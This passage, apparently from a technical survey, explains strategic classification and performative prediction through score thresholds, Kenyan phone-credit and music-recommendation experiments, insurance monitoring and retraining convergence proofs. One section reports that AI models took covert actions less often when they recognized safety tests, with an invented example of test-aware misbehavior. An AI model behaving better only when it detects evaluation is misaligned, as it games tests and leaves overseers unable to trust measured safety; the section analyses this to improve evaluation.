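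Dong and colleagues also drop the assumption that the institution knows people's costs. It deploys a classifier βₜ in each round t, sees only the features x̂ₜ(βₜ) that the person chose to report, and then learns the correct label yₜ. With ℓ as the loss from a decision, its *Stackelberg regret* is

Σₜ ℓ(x̂ₜ(βₜ), yₜ, βₜ) − min_β Σₜ ℓ(x̂ₜ(β), yₜ, β).

Stackelberg regret is policy regret applied to classifiers, since x̂ₜ(β) is what people would have reported in response to β. Suppose an institution used a threshold of 0.6 on 1,000 applicants and made 200 mistakes. If a threshold of 0.8 would have produced none, its Stackelberg regret is 200.

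The institution can work out that it should choose a threshold of 0.8 even if it has only tried 0.6. Nobody in its records reports a score between 0.4 and 0.6, so it can infer that people move their scores by up to 0.2. If the cost per unit of movement is the same everywhere, that is enough to predict the response to every other threshold. The merging car could not make such a prediction from its records at a single p.

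The difference comes from the assumption about costs, which cannot be checked from the records. Suppose raising a score costs 5 per unit up to 0.6 but 20 per unit above it. The records collected with a threshold of 0.6 would be identical. With a threshold of 0.8, though, applicants below 0.75 would not find it worth raising their scores, and the institution would reject 37.5% of the qualified applicants.

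### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge every decision against a person's original features, so any change counts as gaming. But people may also respond to a rule by improving. Suppose that applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 study until their true score is 0.6, at the same cost of 5 per unit. The distribution of reported scores is the same as under gaming, with a fifth of all applicants at 0.6 and nobody between 0.4 and 0.6. But everyone at 0.6 is now qualified, so P(qualified | reported score) hasn't changed. Only the frequency of each score has changed, which corresponds to a visited-state shift.

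The institution can't use the reports to distinguish these cases. It has to see outcomes, such as who goes on to pass the course. If a quarter of those who moved had gamed and the rest had studied, a quarter of the people at 0.6 would turn out to be unqualified.

When studying can make applicants qualified, the argument for a high threshold also becomes an argument for a lower one. At 0.6, the share of applicants who are qualified rises from 40% to 60%, and the institution makes no mistakes. At 0.8, only applicants who were already qualified study, so the share stays at 40%. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* suggests that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the rule leads others to improve. In this example, only the 0.8 threshold imposes that burden, and it leads nobody to become qualified.

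A single threshold also gives people far below it no reason to try, since moving from 0.3 to 0.6 would cost 1.5. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies the use of promotion and relegation between levels to encourage improvement, and acknowledges that this may disadvantage groups for whom effort costs more.

When people work to raise their scores, the scores still predict the outcome only if that work also changes the causes of the outcome. Reading more books might help a child at school, but owning more of them probably doesn't. One proposed defense is therefore to score people only on features that cause the outcome.

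### People who respond imperfectly

In the score example, everyone knows the threshold and moves either exactly to it or not at all. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that if anyone responds in this way, the distribution of reports must have a discontinuity, with a cluster of people at the threshold and an empty gap below it. If costs vary between people, different people move, but they still move to the threshold, so the gap remains. It also remains if people only approximate their best reply, because they may overshoot the threshold but never stop short of it.

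The jump comes from the all-or-nothing reward. In Brückner and Scheffer's spam model, every reduction in the spam score benefits the sender, so messages shift smoothly as the filter changes. But many real decisions are all-or-nothing and still don't produce a jump. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to credit scores from 2003, which show no jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans at the time.

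Their alternative, called *noisy response*, assumes that each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The errors follow a bell curve around the true rule, which spreads the pile into a smooth hump and fills the gap. People could misunderstand the rule or have imperfect control over their own features, so the errors can occur even if the institution publishes the rule in full.

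For a cruder version of this in the score example, suppose half the applicants think the threshold is 0.05 lower than it is, and the other half think it is 0.05 higher. At a true threshold of 0.8, applicants in the first half raise their scores no higher than 0.75, so all those with true scores below 0.8 fail. In the second half, everyone with a true score above 0.65 gets in. The institution now rejects 31% of qualified applicants, and 0.8 is no longer the best threshold. Any threshold from 0.6 to 0.75 would make 7.5% of all decisions wrong, compared with 12.5% at 0.8.

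Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general result in this direction for rules with a single threshold. They consider populations in which nobody puts more effort into changing their features than acceptance is worth, and anyone accepted at one threshold would also be accepted at a lower one. Under mild further conditions, the optimal threshold, and therefore the social burden, is highest among these populations when everyone best-responds exactly. An institution that wrongly assumes perfect gaming will therefore tend to set its threshold too high and burden honest people unnecessarily.

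The assumption also matters if the institution keeps refitting its threshold to the latest data. Suppose it starts at 0.6 and adjusts in steps of 0.01. It sees a cluster of unqualified people at 0.6 and raises the threshold to 0.61 to exclude them, the cluster moves to 0.61, and the cycle repeats. If everyone responds exactly, this stops at 0.7, where half the people in the cluster are qualified and excluding them no longer benefits the institution.

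But if one applicant in ten always reports their true score, the threshold climbs to 0.69, drops back to 0.6 and climbs again. At 0.69, every strategic applicant who started just below the threshold has moved up to it. The only people still reporting scores between 0.6 and 0.69 are honest and qualified, so admitting them appears harmless from the data.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if any fraction of people, however small, never responds and the rest best respond exactly, no threshold is even locally stable. They assume that the chance of being qualified rises steadily with the score. With noisy response, a locally stable threshold exists whatever the fraction. Since real populations surely include some people who don't respond, any conclusion about stability that requires everyone to best respond exactly seems unreliable.

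Another practical advantage of noisy response is that an institution could use surveys and small experiments to estimate how wrong people's beliefs are and how hard it is for them to change their features, then compute the best rule without first deploying bad ones. But the guarantee for this approach is weak. With one feature and an estimate of the noise variance that is 10% too high, it ensures only that the chosen rule's error rate is within 32 percentage points of the lowest possible. The real loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee also requires the noise distribution to have the assumed shape.

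### Who adapts faster

The institution leads in all these models because it publishes a rule and then waits for people to respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on which side adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by tailoring their messages to it. But if the provider retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, they spend most of the week facing a filter that has already adapted to their new messages. They should then choose messages by anticipating how the filter will adapt, which makes them the leader. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, learning on both sides converges to the equilibrium for the order set by their relative speeds.

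In a reported ride-sharing case, drivers logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and came back when fares had risen. The merging car could be just as vulnerable to this kind of coordination. Under the original penalty, the best p for a yield rate y is 2y − 1. Suppose the operator refits the world model every night, while drivers take months to change their habits. Drivers who yield only 60% of the time, whatever the car does, will then bring p down from 0.5 to 0.2.

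Both sides can even do better if the people lead. Zrnic and colleagues show this for an institution that predicts an outcome by linear regression, while people shift their features by up to B to raise their predictions. Suppose B = 2 and the true coefficient is 1. If the institution leads, it expects people to shift by the full 2, so it gives the feature a weight of only 0.2. People gain 0.4, and gaming adds 0.4 to the institution's loss. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the institution lower the weight enough to reduce their gain. The institution then sets the weight at 0.5, people gain 0.5, and the added loss is 0.25.

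This result depends on the regression having no constant term. A real institution would probably add one, and could then subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. Zrnic and colleagues find a similar pattern for logistic regression when only people with the unfavorable label move. In that setting, neither side does worse when the people lead, and in some simulations both do better.

In the score example, the institution does worse as a follower. Suppose the unqualified applicants act as a group, while the qualified report their true scores. If the unqualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 each raise their report by 0.1, their reports match those of qualified applicants between 0.6 and 0.7. The institution can't exclude them without excluding just as many qualified people, so it gets 10% of decisions wrong whether its threshold is 0.6 or 0.7. It would have made no mistakes by leading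 with a threshold of 0.8. However, qualified applicants are accepted without having to raise their reports if the institution keeps the threshold at 0.6.

The group has to coordinate for this to work, because a single applicant's report doesn't move the threshold. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by modeling the whole population's response as one collective action.

### Responders who plan ahead

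A single responder can influence the rule if it deals with the institution repeatedly, as a large company does with a tax office. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies responders who accept a worse result now to mislead the institution and gain later. Suppose an applicant with a true score of 0.5 applies every year, and the threshold is 0.6. Raising the reported score is worth 0.5 to the applicant this year. But if the institution is still learning how far people will move, it may respond by permanently raising the threshold to 0.8. The applicant may do better to report 0.5 and accept rejection until the institution has settled on a low threshold.

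The institution's records would then show applicants who don't game at all, although the same people would start gaming once the rule was final.

The remedy that Haghtalab and colleagues propose is to learn more slowly. If the responder values each round at γ times the one before, and the institution waits D rounds before using what it has seen, then misleading it pays off only in the distant future. The responder will give up at most

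ε = γᴰ / (1 − γ)

in any round. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds brings ε down to about 0.1. In the score example, this means that the distance people are willing to move would appear to be between 0.18 and 0.22 instead of exactly 0.2. The institution can then use a learning method that tolerates errors of this size.

This protection takes time. If applications are annual, 44 rounds take 44 years, though a spam filter might complete that many in a day. The method for strategic classification also assumes that the institution knows γ, and the analysis assumes that the responder knows the learning algorithm.

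### Responders who affect one another

Hardt and colleagues point out that books are cheap, but they wouldn't stay cheap if every parent bought an attic full. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds such effects to the model by making each person's payoff depend on what others report, as well as on the classifier and the person's own costs. If one student falsely claims to be top of the class, the university may not notice, but if twenty do, it will probably investigate.

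For any given classifier, the responders are then playing a game among themselves, and the institution has to predict its Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. If there are several equilibria, the same classifier could lead to different populations, and the response rule would no longer be a function of the policy. Hossain and colleagues show that there is exactly one equilibrium, which the institution can compute efficiently, if the cost of a change grows with the square of its size, any two people harm each other equally, and the total harm is a smooth, convex function of everyone's changes. They also make the strong assumption that the institution knows how people's actions affect one another.

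Such effects make small trials misleading. In the score example, suppose the cost of raising a report is 3 + 10m per unit, where m is the share of all applicants who raise theirs. When everyone faces the rule, a fifth of applicants raise their reports, so the cost is 5 per unit and the largest increase is 0.2, as before. In a trial on a few dozen applicants, m is close to zero, so the cost is about 3 per unit and the largest increase is about 0.33. Based on the trial, the institution would set the threshold at 0.93 to keep out unqualified applicants. When the rule applied to everyone, a third of the qualified applicants would find that threshold too costly to reach.

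## Measured responses of people and AI systems

In the score example, the institution could predict how applicants would respond to a new threshold only because it assumed that raising a score is equally hard everywhere. Researchers can measure how hard it is by varying the rule and recording what people do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this in Kenya, where about a quarter of adults had an outstanding loan from a digital credit app. These apps score applicants on how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits.

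### Paying people to use their phones differently

The researchers and the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, built a similar app and tested it on 1,557 people. The app recorded when they called and texted and which apps they used, but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so the app made weekly payments according to rules that participants could try to exploit.

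Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) paid people regardless of behavior in some weeks, and in others made the payment depend on one behavior, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent in the evening. They drew the rate at random from six values, two penalties and four rewards, with the largest reward eight times the smallest (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix). Together with the weeks without incentives, this gives seven points on the response curve for a behavior. With only two points, they could have fitted a straight line but not checked whether the response was linear.

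People changed their behavior most when doing so was easy. For each extra US cent per text, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. An extra cent for each weekend call with someone outside their contacts produced only about 1.2 more such calls. Incentives for missed calls had weaker effects that were not clearly distinguishable from chance.

The researchers summarize the response to a payment of β per unit of behavior as

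x*(β) = x + β/c,

where x is how much of the behavior a person would do anyway and c measures how costly it is to change. This is a response rule, as y(p) is for the drivers. The payment β plays the part of p, and 1/c plays the part of the slope 0.3. The slope varied a lot between people, with those at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times easier to change their behavior than those at the 10th.

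Participants had only a week to learn how to exploit a rule, and people might find easier methods over several years. To allow for this, the researchers asked focus groups for the most effective ways to change each behavior and discussed such methods with participants at the start. However, each participant faced a personal rule, so the experiment can't show what happens when a population responds to one rule and people interfere with one another.

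### Predicting the response to a new rule

In the next stage, the researchers used the measured costs to predict how participants would respond to rules they had not yet faced, which is the closest case here to the engineers' problem. Each rule estimated a trait, such as income, from three phone behaviors and paid people more for a higher estimate.

One version came from LASSO, a standard form of regression that keeps only the most useful features and assumes that behavior won't change. The other, called *strategy-robust*, minimizes the error that remains after people respond. For a single feature, and leaving out a term that keeps the rule simple, it chooses α and β to minimize the average of

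(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

where y is the correct payment. LASSO leaves out the β/c.

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The standard rule for income therefore added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With the estimated costs, the formula implies that an average participant would make one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, which would reduce texts by only about three a week.

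The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. They randomly assigned the standard or the robust rule, and either showed participants the formula or hid it. The table gives the typical error in the payment (root mean squared error) for income alone, and for income, intelligence and overall phone activity together.

| Typical error, in dollars | Income, standard rule | Income, robust rule | All three traits, standard rule | All three traits, robust rule |
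|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from weeks without incentives | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Predicted, with the formula shown | 4.66 | 3.83 | 4.34 | 3.85 |
| Measured, with the formula hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Measured, with the formula shown | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The model correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better once people saw the formula, but it was less accurate about the size of the advantage. It predicted 83 cents for income, where the measured advantage was 21 cents, and 49 cents for the three traits together, where the measured advantage was 62 cents.

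The predictions were good enough to choose between two rules, but a verifier has to know whether a rule stays within a limit. If the limit had been an error of $4 across the three traits, the robust rule would have passed based on its predicted error of $3.85, but its error in use was $4.31.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later analysis of the experiment, reports that showing people the formula worsened the standard rules' performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rules' performance by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Switching to robust rules therefore removed an estimated 59% of the loss from disclosure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96%.

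The evidence that participants responded to the rule is also thin at this stage. Participants who saw the income formula made about 12 more outgoing calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged, but the standard errors were 9 calls and 15 texts. Those who were only told to act like a high earner made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule encouraged, but these differences were also within the range of chance. When the formula was shown, the income comparison used only 91 participant-weeks for the standard rule and 74 for the robust one.

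Even before anyone responded to the rules, a three-feature model explained only about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence scores. A lender with better features might therefore see a larger or smaller loss from gaming. Still, the experiment randomized the rules, paid real money and checked the predictions against behavior, so it is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

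### What changed in the phone data

Fybish and Susnjak describe strategic behavior as mainly a change in features, and the model's probability distribution is usually assumed to stay the same. Björkegren and colleagues say manipulation changes the distribution of the outcome given the features. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different features. The relation between income and people's natural phone use hasn't changed, but the lender sees only the phone use that people present, so for the lender this is a mechanism shift, as with the reported scores.

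People can also make an indicator less reliable by changing their survey answers without changing their behavior. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian study in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. For anyone using those answers to allocate aid, a report of no television would then be a less reliable sign of poverty.

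A randomized experiment with thousands of participant-weeks is expensive, so an institution might instead ask people to predict responses. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use. The respondents underestimated the costs of changing phone use, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

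In the experiment, outgoing calls were about 14 times as costly to change as outgoing texts, but answers to hypothetical questions implied they were only 1.4 times as costly. Even so, in a simulation based on the measured costs, an income rule designed from these answers achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement over LASSO. Rough knowledge of the costs may be enough to avoid the worst features. The same approach did not improve the intelligence rule, though even using the measured costs improved it by only about a cent.

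### Listeners who adapt to what they think an algorithm counts

In Kenya, both the rule and people's knowledge of it varied. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) varied only what people believed. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online, and kept 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

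Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They asked the rest to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. The player actually chose every song at random, so the policy was the same for everyone and the groups differed only in their beliefs about it.

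People who thought the algorithm was counting likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average. Those who thought it was timing them rated 6.4, and those given no description were roughly halfway between. Listening times differed less between the groups. People who thought the algorithm was timing them seemed to vary their listening more from song to song, as they would if they wanted to signal strong preferences, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

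In the notation of policies and responders, the state is the listener and the song, the action is playing the song, and b is the listener's reaction. The probability of a like for the same kind of song depended on which algorithm the listener believed was in use, so the relation between features and outcome changed. If a streaming service trained a model on reactions from the "timing" group and then announced that it would use likes instead, it would see far more ratings than its model predicted, and might mistakenly conclude that people had come to feel more strongly about music.

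A second comparison tested whether people were planning ahead. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the researchers were studying the tastes of the general population. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds and clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. They also listened to each song for less time. They seem to have been trying to teach the algorithm quickly, even if that meant enjoying the songs less.

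People may also have been trying to please the researchers, since being told that the algorithm tracks likes could sound like a request to like more. Cen and colleagues reply that people given the "timing" description liked less even though it never mentioned likes, and that people who expected recommendations made more use of controls that no instruction mentioned.

These are good arguments that obedience isn't the whole explanation, but one result doesn't fit well with planning either. If people rated songs to improve their recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that people brought habits from real services, where they had learned that likes matter. Habit would explain why even listeners with nothing to gain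 adapted, but it would also mean that some of the response reflects past algorithms and might fade or grow as people learned about the new one.

In a survey, nearly half of the participants said they try to influence algorithms outside the laboratory. Some use private browsing for things they don't want to see again, or keep separate accounts for different moods. Age made little consistent difference to how much people responded. The prospect of recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for infrequent users.

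The experiment shows that people's responses depend on the policy they believe is in use. However, the three descriptions it compares don't lie on a scale, so it doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm gave likes a little more weight. The equivalent in the merge example would be to compare drivers who think the car is timid, drivers who think it is pushy and drivers who have heard nothing about it. An engineer would learn that the car's reputation affects how drivers respond but could not estimate the slope of y(p).

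### Drivers who know that an insurer is watching

Some car insurers offer to record a customer's driving for a few months and then base the price on it. The record is useful only if the customer drives the same way after the recording stops.

Lee, Li and Liu (2025) studied how drivers respond to monitoring, using a year-long randomized field experiment that an insurer ran with a major car rental firm in Asia. Monitored drivers reduced harsh driving significantly, and drivers with a higher underlying risk reduced it more. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) cites the experiment as a case where a response to monitoring worsens prediction.

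The response is so damaging because riskier drivers change their behaviour more. In an invented example, a careful driver brakes harshly twice in 100 kilometres and a reckless one ten times. If monitoring removed one event from each record, the difference would still be eight and the insurer could price it as before. If monitoring instead left the careful driver at two and reduced the reckless one to five, the difference would shrink to three, and ordinary week-to-week variation in traffic could hide it. The insurer would then charge the two drivers similar prices, although their accident rates would be very different once they drove naturally again.

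Two other studies find that people drive more safely when monitored. Jin and Vasserman (2019) used data from a major US insurer and found that drivers became 30% safer while monitored. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* followed customers for up to 26 weeks after they enrolled in a monitoring program and found that their driving improved. In both, customers chose whether to enroll. People who expect to do well, or who are willing to change, may be more likely to sign up, so these results are weaker evidence than the randomized experiment of how everyone would respond.

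Kühne and colleagues contrast two ways for a customer to get a lower premium when a car's color and its safety features both correlate with claims. Fitting safety features is an improvement because it lowers the real probability of a claim, while choosing another color is gaming because it lowers only the predicted probability. Braking gently is a real improvement as long as it lasts, because it prevents accidents during the recording. If the driver goes back to old habits afterwards, the record is misleading about next year's claims in much the same way as the color would be.

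The classification therefore depends on which outcome the insurer wants to predict. The monitored features change in either case. The relation between these features and accidents in the same month may stay the same, because gentle braking is safer whatever the reason for it. But their relation to accidents after monitoring ends must change if the improvement is temporary. An analyst who compares the record only with claims from the monitored period could easily miss that change.

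All these comparisons have only two conditions, monitored and unmonitored, so they can't show whether recording for a year would change people's driving more than recording for a month, or whether the response would grow with the size of the discount. The earlier comparison of gaps in front of Waymo cars and human-driven cars has the same limitation.

### AI systems that recognize a test

An AI system that can tell it is being safety-tested is in a similar position to a monitored driver. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported in September 2025 that models they examined took covert actions less often when they recognized that they were being evaluated. Here the AI system is the responder, and the deployed policy is the developer's way of testing and supervising it. The rate of misbehavior measured in tests may therefore be lower than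 the rate in ordinary use.

A falling misbehavior rate can also mislead. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of its tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognizes and 10% of those it doesn't. Its overall rate is 2.8%. If the next version recognizes 95% of the tests but misbehaves at the same two rates, the overall rate drops to 1.45%. Measured misbehavior falls by almost half, but in ordinary use, where the model has little reason to suspect a test, either version would misbehave close to 10% of the time.

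The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why the developers need to record whether the model recognized each test. With that record, they can see that the model now recognizes more tests but behaves as before within both the recognized and unrecognized groups, which makes the change a visited-state shift. Without it, the model would appear to behave better in the same scenario, and they would probably attribute the improvement to safety training. Recognition is hard to record reliably because a model may not mention it.

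The music experiment suggests keeping the task the same and varying only what the model has reason to believe about who is watching. This measures the effect of the belief, whereas comparing test records with deployment records would mix that effect with differences between the tasks. As with the insurers' customers, testing two conditions measures the difference between them but doesn't show the full response curve.

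Software's response curve should be easier to measure than people's in one respect, because engineers can reset software's memory between tests. If a rival company's cars shared the road with the merging car and the engineers had a copy of the rival's software, they could run it in a simulator at p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Human drivers would remember the earlier values of p, and their responses at 0.8 might depend on whether they had already encountered the car at 0.2.

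But the result would apply only to the version the engineers have, and the rival's next update could respond differently. To measure that response in advance, someone would have to run the rival's training process separately for each value of p, with data from roads where the merging car used that value.

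## How retraining reaches a performatively stable point

Most operators cannot measure a whole response curve before they change a policy, so they usually collect new data, refit the model, deploy the result, and repeat when behavior shifts. Whether this process converges depends largely on how strongly people respond to each new policy.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that economists studied a version of this problem in the 1950s, in response to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast can come true even though publishing it changes the outcome. They showed that it can if the outcome lies in a fixed range and depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is 70% minus 0.4 times the share a poll predicts, because supporters of the favorite stay home. A forecast of 50% then comes true. The theorem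 guarantees that such a forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it.

### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner were co-authors, and their later survey shares the title.) Let θ be the parameters of a model and z a data point, meaning a person's features and outcome. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of data points that deploying θ produces. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on z, its *performative risk* is

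PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. To separate the two roles, let DPR(φ, θ) be the average loss of θ on data that φ produced. Tests on old records estimate DPR(old, new), while the operator wants to know DPR(new, new). The two solution concepts are then:

- θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ produces, so θ minimizes DPR(θ, ·).
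- θ is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it produces itself, so θ minimizes PR.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature x is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. With squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, θ is 0.25 for the stable model and 0.33 for the optimal one. When x = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. It still has a lower expected loss, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*.

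The map D depends only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model in January and in June must produce the same distribution, whatever the operator deployed in between. For the merging car, this means drivers have fully adapted to each p before anyone collects data.

Retraining can only settle if D doesn't change too abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues call D *ε-sensitive* if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

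for every pair of models. W is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance. It treats the distributions as two piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

In the merge example, let z be +1 if a driver yields to a push and −1 if not. Raising p by 0.1 lowers the yield rate by 0.03, which moves 3% of the probability from +1 to −1, a distance of 2. The work is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. Dividing by the 0.1 change in p gives ε = 0.6, twice the magnitude of the slope of y(p).

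### Why retraining contracts

Let G(θ) be the model that an operator gets by deploying θ, collecting unlimited data and refitting. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues makes two assumptions about the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upward at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2. (In this part γ is not the discount factor.) The loss must also be β-smooth in the data, so that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss in θ by at most β. Then, for any two models θ and φ,

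‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

The proof, in the shorter form that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give, has four steps.

1. G(φ) is the best model for the data from D(φ), so the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero on that data.
2. On data from D(θ), the average slope at the same point can differ from zero. Smoothness limits the difference to β times the distance between the two distributions, and sensitivity limits that distance to ε‖θ − φ‖.
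3. By strong convexity, if the slope at some point is g, the minimum is no further away than g/γ.
4. The best model for D(θ) is therefore within εβ‖θ − φ‖/γ of G(φ).

If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

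### The retraining path of the merging car

For the car, the loss is p²/2 − pz, the negative of what a policy earns. Its slope in p is p − z, so γ and β are both 1 and the theorem promises contraction by a factor of 0.6. The refitted policy is

p′ = 2y(p) − 1 = 0.8 − 0.6p,

so the factor is exactly 0.6 and the bound is as tight as possible. Suppose the operator starts at p = 0.2.

| Round | Share of merges with a push, p | Conflicts per push, predicted from the last round | Conflicts per push, once drivers adapt |
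|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | – | 16.0% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 16.0% | 30.4% |
| 2 | 0.392 | 30.4% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 0.565 | 21.8% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 0.461 | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Limit | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |

The policy overshoots in alternating directions before settling at p = 0.5, where drivers yield 75% of the time. Each change in p is −0.6 times the previous one, and this ratio can also be used to infer how strongly drivers respond.

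The first retrained policy breaks the 30% safety limit, although the starting policy and the stable one both meet it. A proof that retraining converges therefore doesn't guarantee that the policies along the way are safe. Retraining also takes seven rounds to get within 0.01 of the stable point, which is 21 months if drivers need three months to adapt to each policy.

If drivers respond twice as strongly, with y(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, retraining gives p′ = 0.8 − 1.2p. From 0.2, the policy goes to 0.56, 0.128, 0.646, 0.024 and 0.771. The next value would be negative, so the car stops pushing. The policy then alternates between 0 and 0.8 forever, provided that the car makes a few test pushes at p = 0 to supply data for refitting. At 0.8, drivers refuse 58% of pushes. A stable point still exists at about 0.364, but retraining moves the policy away from it.

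The same problem can occur with the original drivers if the operator changes the goal. If the operator halves the penalty to p²/4 to make the car less hesitant, γ also halves and the contraction factor rises from 0.6 to 1.2. Starting from p = 0.5, retraining then alternates between p = 1 and p = 0.4, so the car is fully assertive in one release and timid in the next.

One remedy is to move only part of the way toward the refitted policy. With half steps and the original drivers, the car goes from 0.2 to 0.44, then 0.488, then 0.498, without breaking the safety limit. With the more responsive drivers, it goes from 0.2 to 0.38, then 0.362, then 0.364, so it settles, which it did not do under full retraining. For this loss, a half step equals one step of gradient descent, and Perdomo and colleagues call the general version *repeated gradient descent*.

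Half steps work here because drivers' responses counteract the change, so full retraining overshoots. If the responses reinforce the change, smaller steps may only slow the divergence.

### Dropping an assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of its assumptions is dropped. Their counterexamples all have a single parameter θ and an outcome y that θ fully determines.

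| What goes wrong | Loss | Outcome y under θ | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| D jumps | (y − θ)² | 0 if θ ≥ ½, otherwise 1 | Alternates between 0 and 1; no stable point exists |
| The loss is not strongly convex | βyθ, with θ from −1 to 1 | εθ | Alternates between −1 and 1, although 0 is stable |
| The loss is not smooth in the data | C·max(−1, yθ) + γ(θ − 1)²/2, with C large | εθ | Alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
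| ε is at least γ/β | (y − θ)² | 1 + εθ | Never settles; if ε = 1, no stable point exists |

In the last row, where ε is 1.5, retraining moves the model from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on without bound, away from a stable point at −2. This is the reinforcing case, in which taking smaller steps doesn't make retraining converge.

The second row is perhaps the most surprising, since retraining fails to settle for any positive ε. A linear loss has no curvature, so even a tiny slope puts the best model at one end of its range. The data then shift slightly in the other direction, and the next model goes to the opposite end. Strong convexity mainly makes training faster in ordinary machine learning, but here it can determine whether retraining settles at all.

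The loss also explains why the threshold climbed in the score example, where an institution kept refitting and its threshold went from 0.6 to 0.69 and back. When the threshold moves by a small amount, reported scores move by at most 0.4 times as much in total, so the sensitivity is low. But the institution's loss was its number of mistakes, which jumps whenever the threshold passes an applicant. That loss is neither convex nor smooth, so the theorem doesn't apply.

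These counterexamples are worst cases, and retraining often converges even when the theorems' conditions fail. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 records from a public credit dataset. Applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, and shifted them by −εθ to lower their predicted risk of default. The theorem's limit γ/β was below about 0.03, so only the weakest response tested, ε = 0.01, satisfied it. No setting satisfied the stricter condition for repeated gradient descent, yet it converged when ε was small and diverged only when ε was large. Because the simulation used real borrowers' data but assumed their responses, it is evidence about how conservative the theorem's conditions are, not about how lenders' retraining behaves in practice.

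Real operators also have limited data. In that case, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that the model enters a small neighborhood of the stable point and stays there, provided ε is below half the earlier limit. Their proof requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is of little use for a model with hundreds of features.

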